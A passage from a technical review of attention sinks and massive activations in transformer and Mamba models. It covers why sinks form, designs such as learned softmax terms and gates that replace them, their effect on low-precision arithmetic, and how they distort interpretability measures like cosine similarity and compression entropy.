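A sink formed on the first token with or without BOS, as the theory predicts, since any token that all others can attend to can serve as the sink. But the models that kept their usual input had nearly the same loss, even though their sink ratios ranged from 28 to 91 percent. If sinks prevented serious harm from over-mixing, one would expect the model at 28 percent to do worse, although a small number of sinks may be enough for models of this size.

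The two rows with losses above 7 also weaken the Gemma test. A model trained with BOS always in first place breaks down when BOS is removed, and its heads then spread the attention they would have given BOS over ordinary tokens. More mixing after the removal would therefore follow from any theory in which heads use BOS to stay idle.

### Why sinks and not some other pattern

A head can avoid mixing tokens without a sink if each token attends only to itself. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, call this diagonal attention and find that it is common in trained transformers. So the need to limit mixing does not by itself explain sinks.

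They also show that spreading attention more evenly need not make tokens more alike. In their model, each token is a shared vector plus an individual part, and a head's value and output matrices combine into one matrix $W$. $B$ describes the variation of the individual parts, and $\beta$ is the strength of the residual connection. Moving from diagonal to even attention then raises the average cosine similarity if $\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)>0$ and lowers it if $\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)+\mathrm{tr}(BW^\top W)<0$.

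The case $W=wI$ with $\beta=1$ shows why. The first condition becomes $w>0$ and the second $-1<w<0$. Suppose the shared and individual parts all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, so that two tokens have a cosine of 0.5. Uniform attention over many tokens averages out the individual parts and adds $w$ times the shared part to each token. With $w=0.5$, the shared part grows to 1.5 and the cosine rises to 0.69, while with $w=-0.5$ the shared part shrinks to 0.5 and the cosine falls to 0.20. A head can therefore mix tokens and still make them easier to tell apart.

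In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B, Súkeník and colleagues found that more even attention makes tokens more similar in most heads. This supports the claim by Barbero and colleagues that over-mixing is a danger in existing models. But the weight matrices in those models were learned alongside sinks, and a model trained with even attention might learn different ones.

Súkeník and colleagues explain why training favors sinks over diagonal attention, in which each token attends to itself. Training usually penalizes large weights, and they prove that under a wide range of conditions a sink needs smaller weights. As a simplified example, suppose all normalized vectors have the same length, ordinary tokens have a cosine of 0.8 with one another, and each has a cosine of −0.2 with BOS. If a head scores pairs by their cosine times a constant $c$, a token's score with itself is $c$ and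 its score with other ordinary tokens is $0.8c$, a lead of only $0.2c$. If the head uses $-c$ instead, BOS scores $0.2c$ and ordinary tokens score $-0.8c$ or less, a lead of at least $c$, so diagonal attention needs five times the weight to get the same lead.

The negative cosine is realistic. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, the cosine between BOS and each of 256 other tokens stayed below zero throughout the middle layers. This also shows why a sink takes little to maintain, since every head can use the same direction, set apart from all other tokens.

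### What massive activations add

A token that puts 99 percent of its attention on the sink hardly mixes with other ordinary tokens, but it receives almost all of the sink's value vector. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens.

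Normalization may explain how a sink's value vector can be close to zero. It turns a token with massive activations into a nearly fixed input, so the value matrix has to suppress only one combination of channels.

The paper's main test suppressed massive activations entirely and removed the sink token's value vector, and the attention sinks could then recover. This fits the theory because a sink with no value to pass on no longer needs a massive activation to keep it from mixing with other tokens.

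Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead conclude that massive activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys, because none develop in their model that normalizes its inputs only for queries and keys. The division of labor can also explain this result, since a massive activation in that model would enlarge the sink's value and so increase mixing with the sink.

Whether a shared update from the sink does any harm depends on how one measures similarity. Adding the same vector to every token leaves the distances between tokens unchanged but changes the angles. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5 after each gains the same third vector of length 1, perpendicular to both. Normalization then scales the longer vectors down, which shrinks the differences between them, so the next block receives more similar inputs.

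The theory is also meant to explain why gates and changes to normalization can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The retraining results match this pattern for normalization, but for gates the match depends on how one measures a sink.

### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, makes a stronger claim, that on some tasks a softmax model has no alternative to a sink. The task imitates heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma. Each text starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position $j$. Every token except BOS carries random numbers as its content, and fixed indicators mark which token is BOS and which is the trigger. The required output is an average at the trigger and zero elsewhere:

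$$y_j=\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x_k,\qquad y_i=0\ \text{ for } i\ne j$$

The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible text, so a model cannot do well by being right on average.

The main theorem concerns a single layer with one softmax head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a loss below which every such model satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$A_{i,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } i\ne j$$

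As the error approaches zero, nearly all attention at every non-trigger position must therefore go to BOS.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a head has almost no error but often leaves a fixed share of its attention on an ordinary token where the output should be zero. The value matrix must then map the contents of such tokens to nearly zero. The values of several tokens cannot reliably cancel instead, because their contents are independent and the model must also handle very short texts. But at the trigger, the same matrix has to pass these contents on. Take two texts that each consist of BOS, an ordinary token and the trigger, and differ only in the ordinary token's content, which is $z$ in one and $z'$ in the other. The correct outputs differ by $\tfrac12(z-z')$. If the value matrix erases both $z$ and $z'$, the actual outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value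 they contain, which cannot produce every required difference. Attention on BOS does not create this conflict because the head never has to pass on BOS's content.

The conflict disappears when ReLU attention replaces softmax. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU attention model that solves the task perfectly and never attends to BOS from non-trigger positions, because ReLU can set every weight to zero. The theorem extends to other attention functions if their weights always sum to at least some fixed positive number and adding a token never increases the weight of another. Sigmoid attention does not meet the first condition, and neither does softmax with 1 added to the denominator. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that models with unnormalized sigmoid attention form no sinks.

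As predicted, on texts of 16 tokens, a trained softmax model put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, while a trained ReLU model with comparable accuracy put almost none there.

### From one task to language modeling

Language modeling does not explicitly require a head to output zero. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a head can also stop communication between tokens by returning a transformed copy of the token itself, as a feed-forward block would. They call this a soft switch, and an output of zero a hard switch. They prove that, under conditions they checked in pretrained models, a head is a hard switch exactly when it is a sink. Their result also covers Ran-Milo's main theorem without assuming that any pair of tokens likely to appear somewhere in a text can also appear at positions two and three, which they consider a strong assumption. It is still unclear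 how often a language model needs a hard switch rather than a soft one.

The one-layer theorem also depends on the layer having only one head. Two softmax heads can come arbitrarily close to solving the task with no attention on BOS at non-trigger positions. At those positions, both heads spread their attention evenly over all tokens except BOS, and the second head's value matrix is the negative of the first's, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head attends to BOS instead, leaving the first head's average. Ran-Milo's trained two-head models still formed sinks, so their training favored a solution with sinks even though the task does not require one in a layer with two heads.

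The theorem guarantees much less for models with several layers. It covers stacks of single-head attention layers without residual connections, and guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one non-trigger position of almost every text. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink. A language model with a sink ratio of 5.8 percent could easily satisfy the theorem's guarantee, so the theorem does not conflict with the low ratios that Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured in softmax models. But it also cannot explain why most heads in Llama 3.1 405B have sinks.

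Normalized weights may not be the only cause of sinks. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reports concentrated weights in Mamba, a type of model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention, so the weights have to be reconstructed from that state. Their peak concentration was 0.23 to 0.31, compared with 0.57 to 0.78 in nine transformers, and it fell sharply when Balasubramanian kept the model from adjusting how strongly it writes to the state for each token. Ran-Milo cites Mamba as a model without sinks. Part of the disagreement is about the threshold, since Mamba's peaks exceed Balasubramanian's threshold of 0.20 but would mostly fall below one of 0.3. Ran-Milo's theorem holds either way, because it shows that softmax is enough to force a sink on one task, not that softmax is the only possible cause.

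### Sinks as points of reference

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that sinks provide the fixed reference points a model needs to compare the directions of its tokens. They deny that sinks are an architectural artifact. They distinguish three arrangements. Llama, Mistral and Gemma use one reference point, the BOS token. Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 use several tokens, such as commas. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which have no causal mask, use the tokens at both ends of the text.

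The evidence comes from measurements on Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. Ruscio and colleagues treat attention as a network of links and find that in Llama 3.2 3B it looks like a star centered on BOS. In that model, all 120 heads that specialize in one token target the first. In Qwen2.5 7B, only seven heads specialize, and 65.4 percent of their targets are commas. But the average number of reference tokens is 1.23 in Qwen and 1.00 in Llama, so by this measure the contrast between one reference point and many is small.

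There is stronger evidence against their explanation of why the sink forms at BOS. They argue that RoPE gives the first token an advantage because it rotates that token's key by an angle of zero. But in most models the sink survived when Kiya and colleagues changed that rotation, and sinks also form without any positional encoding.

A sink's key is stable. Su and colleagues describe methods that use this stability to decide which tokens to keep in a model's cache, for instance by treating tokens nearly perpendicular to the sink as more informative. But a head that uses the sink only to stay idle also needs a stable key, so stability does not show that the model uses the sink as an origin.

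The theories make different predictions about the sink's value vector. Ruscio and colleagues argue that attending to the sink orients a token's vector, which requires the sink's value to be large enough to affect that vector. If the sink instead lets an attention head stay idle, the sink's value should be close to zero, as An and colleagues and Gu and colleagues measured in two Llama models. Ruscio and colleagues report that the sink's value aligns closely with the updates to other tokens in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, with a score of 0.97, but only 0.51 in the middle layer. They did not retrain models or test whether performance depends on this alignment.

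### By-product and function

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the overlap of sinks and massive activations "largely an architectural artifact". This claim concerns why the two phenomena occur together, not whether sinks do anything, so it is compatible with the position of Ruscio and colleagues, who reject the claim that sinks are useless. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also give sinks a function, describing them as a "learned workaround" that lets a model switch heads off. Ruscio and colleagues derive reference points from softmax and positional encoding, so in their theory, too, sinks depend on the model's design.

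The remaining disagreements are about facts and don't depend on the word "artifact". They concern whether long contexts encourage sinks or make them unnecessary, whether massive activations act through keys or values, and whether a sink's value vector orients other tokens.

A short calculation shows how a workaround can be useful. Suppose the sink has a value of zero and receives a share $A_s$ of the attention. The head's output is then

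$$o=\sum_{j\ne s}A_j v_j=(1-A_s)\sum_{j\ne s}\frac{A_j}{1-A_s}\,v_j$$

The sum on the right is ordinary softmax attention over all tokens except the sink, and the factor in front of it is a gate between 0 and 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also identifies this factor as an implicit gate. The gate lets a head adjust the size of its output for each token, which softmax over ordinary tokens does not allow. The model needs the sink for this only because the architecture has no other gate, and models with an explicit gate make little use of the sink.

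The same paper finds that gating also has a drawback, which it calls head collapse. Once heads can gate themselves, a few of them contribute most of the output. In standard attention, the collapse becomes pronounced only after the sink has formed. With an explicit gate, it can begin without a sink, so replacing the sink with a gate would not prevent it.

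## Evidence from released models and other architectures

The retraining experiments show that models of up to 7 billion parameters can predict text well with few or no first-token sinks. Since 2025, several developers have released much larger models with a built-in substitute for the sink. The developers describe the designs in their reports but give little information about whether the sink disappeared.

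### The learned term in gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number $b$ that adds a term to the denominator of softmax:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This is the softmax with an added 1 from the retraining experiments, except that the extra term's score is learned instead of fixed at 0.

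The term is also a gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the formula gives exactly the same weights as ordinary softmax multiplied by a sigmoid:

$$w_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell-b)\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \ell=\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The gate closes when the overall match $\ell$ between the query and the visible tokens is well below $b$. A head can therefore close the gate only by giving every token a low score, whereas gated attention computes its gate from the token's vector with separate weights.

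The number of visible tokens also affects $\ell$. gpt-oss alternates between layers in which a token can attend only to a window of 128 tokens and layers in which it can attend to up to 131,072. If all scores are 0 and $b$ is 9.4, the total attention is about 1 percent over 128 tokens but 92 percent over 131,072. A fixed $b$ therefore suits the window layers better. The term is also more useful there because later tokens cannot attend to the first token. Su and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which also uses sliding windows, as another model with this term.

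MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a post by the researcher who began the cache experiments, compares the term $b$ with a dedicated sink token. A sink token has a key, so its score can vary with the query, while $b$ is the same for every query. The difference may be small in practice, because a query can still give $b$ more weight by lowering the scores of all real tokens.

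OpenAI's description of the architecture includes no measurements of attention on the first token or comparison with a model that lacks the learned term. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that gpt-oss-20b still relies on massive activations at the BOS token because the learned term has no value vector. A head can use the term to stay idle, but not to add a constant update as a broadcast sink does. This remains a hypothesis, and in Gu and colleagues' small models the sink moved to an extra key even though that key's value was zero.

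### Gated attention in released models

Alibaba's Qwen team developed the gate that Qiu and colleagues tested and adopted it in Qwen3-Next in 2025. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses gated attention. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use softmax attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which carries a fixed-size running state from token to token.

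Rizwan and colleagues note that Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements. Even with such measurements, an average over the model would cover only a quarter of the layers, because the linear layers have no softmax weights.

Comparing Kimi K3, gpt-oss and Llama with one another cannot show what a gate or a learned term does. The models also differ in size, training data, length of training and attention windows, and any of these could change the sinks or the benchmark scores. Isolating the effect of a design requires two models that differ only in that design. A developer's choice of a design is also weak evidence that it removes sinks, since developers may choose it for speed, stability or simplicity.

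### MiniMax's test of the learned term

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran such a comparison while developing the attention method for its open-weight model MiniMax-M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a small index network selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query and group of heads, and the heads in that group attend only to those blocks.

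In early experiments, Lai and colleagues forced the index network to include the first block of the text. When they dropped this rule, the network still learned to select that block in all layers and heads. In the two layers they plotted, every sampled head gave the first token a substantial share of its attention. Because nearly every query selected the same early block, they had to divide the work on that block among many processing units.

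Lai and colleagues then added gpt-oss's learned term to a 16-layer pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters. In some heads, the term absorbed most of the attention that would otherwise have gone to a sink. In others, it received little attention and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on tasks for AI agents did not improve consistently. They left the term out of the final design, citing the remaining sinks, the added complexity and the extra parameters. The extra parameters can hardly have mattered, since the term adds only 512, one for each of the 32 heads in each of the 16 layers.

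The test shows that a model given a substitute for the old sink will not necessarily learn to use it. A head can stay idle with either the first token or the learned term, so which one it uses might depend on chance early in training. Unlike the learned term, the first token can also provide a query-dependent score and a constant update. Lai and colleagues plot the attention results but do not report how many heads kept the old sink, so the size of the effect is unclear.

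*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports a clearer result from smaller models, with 124 million parameters. The sink moved to an extra softmax slot in every variant that had one. Models with only a gate kept a sink at the first token. With one type of gate, this sink was as strong as in the standard model, but its value vector was of ordinary length, while the standard model's was unusually short. A gate can block the sink's contribution, so the value vector no longer has to be short. An ordinary value norm in such a model would therefore not prove that the sink contributes anything to the attention output.

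These results come from one training run per variant. They also conflict with the larger retraining experiments, in which gates removed most first-token sinks. Gate type, model size and training length could all contribute to the difference.

### Why outliers matter for low-precision arithmetic

Developers have a practical reason to remove massive activations, whatever their function in the model. Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and speeds up computation, but a few extreme values can ruin the precision of the rest. An 8-bit format has 256 levels. If these are spread evenly from −2,600 to 2,600, neighboring levels are about 20 apart, and an ordinary value of 0.2 rounds to zero.

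Normalization reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. RMSNorm limits entries to a size of 64 in a model with 4,096 channels, but a single scale from −64 to 64 still has steps of 0.5, which is coarse when most entries have a size of about 1. Using separate scales for different tokens limits the loss of precision to the massive token, but requires extra computation while the model runs.

This is why Bondarenko and colleagues' standard BERT model failed after conversion to 8 bits. Some methods use sinks instead of removing them. CushionCache, described in MIT HAN Lab's post, places a specially designed sink at the start of the text to reduce outliers elsewhere.

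The post also speculates that the learned term helped OpenAI to compress most of gpt-oss's weights to 4.25 bits each, which allows gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte processor. But the format compresses weights, whereas massive activations arise while the model runs. OpenAI also continued training with the compressed weights, so the models could adapt to the compression. The speculation could still be right, because unusually large weights help to produce massive activations, but nothing in the model card supports it.

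Running a model at low precision is a reason to remove its activation outliers, but not its attention sinks. Changes to normalization can remove the outliers without removing the sinks, so a model that works well at low precision may still have attention maps dominated by its first token.

### Do weaker sinks improve recall?

A sink takes up attention that could go to useful tokens, so removing it might help a model find information in a long text. Rizwan and colleagues plan to test this at one million tokens but have not yet done so. Their paper contains a plan for measuring Kimi K3, figures from other studies, and experiments on four models of about 1 million parameters each. They trained these models on texts of 96 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 768.

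The large effect of gating that they cite comes from Qiu and colleagues, who also provide the best evidence on long texts. After Qiu's team extended their models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context retrieval and reasoning, while the ungated model scored 31.7. The gated model also had weaker sinks, but that may not be why it scored higher, because the gate also changes what every head can output.

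The small models had to find the value that belonged to a given key. Guessing among all values would succeed 8.3 percent of the time, and guessing among only the values that occurred in the text would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table shows the average over three training runs.

| Model | First-token attention, 96 tokens | Recall, 96 tokens | First-token attention, 768 tokens | Recall, 768 tokens |
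|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.6% | 32.0% | 12.6% | 26.3% |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1% | 28.1% | 10.3% | 31.8% |
| Mostly linear attention | 18.3% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| The same, with attention over earlier layers | 20.2% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |

These results can't show whether weaker sinks improve recall. The two models with linear attention never learned the task, which Rizwan and colleagues attribute to leaving a correction step out of the linear layers. The gate also barely worked, staying mostly open with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. The difference in sinks between the first two models is also small compared with the variation between training runs. First-token attention in the three softmax runs was 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent.

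Rizwan and colleagues conclude that sinks and position bias are separate problems, citing a test at 768 tokens in which they say the gated model had the weaker sink but depended more on where the answer was. Their table shows that the gated model depended less on the answer's position. Its recall rose only from 35.7 percent in the first quarter of the text to 35.9 percent in the last, while the softmax model's rose from 20.6 to 35.8 percent. With roughly 96 test texts per quarter, chance could account for much of this difference.

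A more informative experiment changed which positions the softmax model was trained to predict. When the training loss covered every position, the first token received 31.6 percent of the attention. When it covered only the answer, the share was 4.9 percent, and all three runs were within half a point of each other. Recall was about the same, at 32.0 and 33.3 percent. This fits the idea that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where attention isn't useful. But the second model also learned from only one prediction per text, and sinks generally grow with training, so it may have had less opportunity to form one.

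The threshold in the planned test of Kimi K3 does not account for text length. Rizwan and colleagues will count the sink as fixed if the first token gets less than 5 percent of the attention at every length. In their softmax model, the first token's share fell from 31.6 to 12.6 percent as the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens, but it rose from 30 to 97 times the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. At one million tokens, 5 percent would be about 50,000 times an even share.

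### A state sink without softmax

Mamba models, which have no attention weights, provide a test of explanations based on softmax alone. In simplified form, each part of the model updates its running state $h$ as

$$h_t=e^{-a\Delta_t}h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $B_t$ determines how the input enters the state, and $a$ is a positive learned number. The gate $\Delta_t$ depends on the token. With $a=1$, a gate of 3 keeps only 5 percent of the old state and writes strongly, while a gate of 0.01 keeps 99 percent and writes little. The gates of different tokens don't have to sum to anything.

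*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the gate is disproportionately active at boundary tokens such as BOS and line breaks, a pattern it calls a state sink. Special treatment of boundary tokens therefore does not require softmax. This is consistent with the evidence that softmax causes attention sinks in transformers, because writing strongly to the state is a different operation from attending to an idle token. A boundary is also a sensible place to reset a state. The end-of-sequence token also marks a boundary, and it usually remained the strongest sink in Kim and colleagues' gated transformers.

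Identifying the parts of the model responsible for the state sink proved difficult. Jiang and Zhang first selected the units whose gates responded specifically to BOS. They then ranked all units by four other measures:

- the size of extreme input activations
- how long information survives in the state
- how often the gate exceeds a high value
- the built-in rate of decay

They had predicted that at least three of the four would agree with their selection, with an overlap above 0.4 (shared units divided by all units in either set). The overlap was at most 0.15 in all seven models, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Studies that use different measures may therefore be using the same name for different units.

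In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share gates. Jiang and Zhang compared two equally large sets of heads. Set A contains the heads that respond specifically to BOS, and set B contains the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set has 254 heads, and only 13 heads are in both. The table shows how much more the loss rose when they silenced each set than when they silenced random heads. An increase of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

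| Model and predicted tokens | Set A | Set B | Heads only in A | Heads only in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight after BOS | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight after BOS | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B matched or exceeded the effect of set A in every case, so heads other than those that respond specifically to BOS also matter. The evidence that two separate sets have the same effect is weaker, because the last row is the only one where both sets still have a clear effect without the shared heads. In the third row, set B's effect seems to depend on the 13 heads it shares with set A.

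The gate signal was also a poor guide to what these heads do. Changing the gate's input in the selected Mamba-2 heads altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The change to the input left each gate's learned constant in place, so it did not switch the gates off. In Mamba-2 2.7B, silencing the selected heads reduced successful retrievals from 30 out of 30 to none on a text of 1,024 tokens, while silencing the same number of other heads with high gate activity left all 30 intact.

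## Interpretability results that sinks and outliers have distorted

In Mamba-2, gate activity was easy to measure but a poor indicator of what a head contributed. Attention weights have the same weakness, as researchers found in BERT.

### Attention to separators in BERT

Clark and colleagues reported heavy attention to separators in BERT's middle layers and found evidence against the idea that each separator collects a summary of its text segment for other tokens to use. The separators attended almost entirely to separators, so they collected little from the surrounding words. From about layer 5 onward, small changes in the attention to separators would have barely changed the model's output. Su and colleagues describe similar targets at other depths, with early heads attending to the CLS token and deep heads to punctuation.

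Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, corrected the attention map itself. A head's output for token $i$ is a sum over all tokens $j$, so they measured the length of each term instead of the weight alone:

$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad \text{contribution of } j=\lVert A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the output matrix. If a separator gets 60 percent of the attention and its vector has length 0.05, it contributes 0.03, while a word with 5 percent of the attention and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.05. BERT's separators have short vectors, and most of their apparent importance disappeared after the correction.

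This measure ignores direction, so two large contributions both look important even if they cancel. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* by measuring how far each token moves the output along a chosen direction $w$. For a single head, token $j$'s contribution is $A_{ij}\,w^\top v_j$, which can be negative. A sink whose value vector is zero contributes nothing, however much attention it receives.

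A sink with a share of zero can still have an effect. Its main effect is to keep the other tokens' attention weights low, and the calculation doesn't count this because it holds those weights fixed.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k x_k\,y_k}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A channel that is large in both vectors can dominate their dot product. Suppose two vectors both have a value of 30 in one channel and unrelated values of 1 or −1 in the other 767. The shared channel contributes 900 to the dot product, and the other products roughly cancel. The cosine similarity is about 900/1,667, or 0.54, although the vectors have nothing else in common.

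In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few outlier channels, often only one to three, dominated the cosine similarities between word vectors in several language models, making the vectors look more alike than they were. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) explains that Timkey and van Schijndel corrected this by standardizing the channels, subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

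The problem also occurs in speech models. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.46 between 1,000 random pairs of vectors from wav2vec2, and found that some channels had disproportionately high average values.

Channels like these are large at most tokens, so they resemble the outlier features described by Dettmers and colleagues. A massive activation occurs at only a few tokens and does not directly affect the cosine between two ordinary tokens. But it affects any statistic computed over all tokens, such as a variance or an average, because one sink token can outweigh thousands of others.

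### A case from research on refusal

In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) encountered this problem while studying how language models refuse harmful requests and represent moral content. He looked for directions in the residual stream by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on another. Two directions with a high cosine similarity might represent the same concept.

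Reblitz-Richardson judged whether a cosine similarity was high by comparing it with the similarity between random directions that had the same covariance as real activations. If one channel holds most of the variance, nearly all of these random directions point along it or directly away from it. Two of them then have an absolute cosine close to 1, which a real pair can hardly exceed.

The table shows this in three models. Its last column gives the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

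$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. A hundred equal variances give a ratio of 100, and a single nonzero one gives 1.

| Model | Variance in the largest channel | 95th percentile of random cosines | Participation ratio, raw and standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 → 39 |
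| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 → 89 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 → 94 |

Qwen's ratio of 1.0 means almost all the variance lies along one direction. Since the largest channel accounts for only 59 percent of it, other channels must vary with that channel, as the channels of a massive activation do.

In Qwen, the directions for two data sets, one on ethics and one on moral content, had a cosine of 0.90. Random directions often score higher, so this is not strong evidence for a shared concept. A threshold based on random directions would be so high that it would also miss a real overlap. Reblitz-Richardson corrects for this by standardizing each channel using a sample without sink tokens, then recomputing both the directions and the threshold.

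Massive activations did not distort every measurement. Llama's refusal direction comes from the control tokens at the end of the prompt, where standardization only lowered the threshold for a related test from 0.148 to 0.114. In OLMo-3, a test at those tokens failed because the activations there occupied few dimensions. Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random threshold of 0.557, even though the largest channel held only 0.2 percent of the variance.

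At the control tokens, the directions for refusal and moral judgment had a cosine similarity of 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, below the random thresholds of 0.42 and 0.51. These values show only that the test detected no overlap, since 95 percent of random pairs also fall below the threshold. They are too weak to support Reblitz-Richardson's reading of such results as a sign that the models actively separate the two.

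Behavioral tests, such as removing a direction and checking whether the model still refuses, do not use the random threshold and were unaffected. The evidence comes from one research program. The documented distortions are in measurements that safety conclusions can rest on, but no published safety conclusion is known to have been overturned because of sinks or massive activations.

### Do the middle layers compress their input?

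Several studies have found that a language model's representations seem to shrink to a few dimensions in the middle layers and expand again near the end. The usual measure starts from a table $X$ with one row per token. If $\sigma_j$ are its singular values, the share of the squared length along each direction and the resulting entropy are

$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},\qquad H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

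A low entropy means that a few directions hold most of the total squared length.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces the drop to massive activations. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ over all unit vectors $v$, so any choice of $v$ gives a lower limit. Choosing the direction of the massive row $x_0$ gives

$$\sigma_1^2\ \ge\ \lVert x_0\rVert^2+\sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

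where $\theta_i$ is the angle between row $i$ and the massive row.

A set of 100 perpendicular rows of length 1 is as spread out as 100 rows can be, and its entropy is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Suppose a row of length 1,000 is added, perpendicular to the rest. Its squared length is 1,000,000, and the squared lengths of the other rows sum to 100, so it accounts for 99.99 percent of the total. The entropy falls to about 0.0015, although the original 100 rows have not changed.

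In real models, the entropy fell at the same layers where the BOS token's vector became long, and the correlation between the two changes averaged −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the entropy limit derived from this inequality nearly matched the measured values. The BOS vector's length relative to the other tokens' vectors matters more than its length alone. In Gemma 7B, for example, the BOS vector starts out long and the other tokens' vectors shrink.

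The paper interprets this pattern as part of a sequence of mixing, compression and refinement. In this account, the middle layers compress what the early layers have mixed, while sinks limit further mixing. As evidence, the paper reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations work best at 25 to 75 percent of its depth, while next-token prediction keeps improving through the last layer.

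The entropy could also reflect little more than one token, and the paper's main causal test cannot rule this out. When the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to BOS in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. But deleting the one huge row from the example would also restore the entropy, whether or not the other rows were compressed. Measuring the other tokens separately would be a better test, but the paper does not report that measurement.

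Delisle and Tan (2026) ran a test close to that one in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They used texts of up to 128 tokens and measured how much of the variance in a middle layer's activations lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without first position and special tokens |
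|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, Gemma, and Llama with its BOS token, most of the apparent compression came from one token per text. In the other rows, the compression remained after the exclusion, probably because later tokens also had massive activations. Results from Qwen3 8B support this explanation. Removing the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme norms, or about one token per 128-token text, lowered PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 percent.

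*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks in some models that differ from the BOS sink, and a filter based on position, such as dropping the first position, would miss them.

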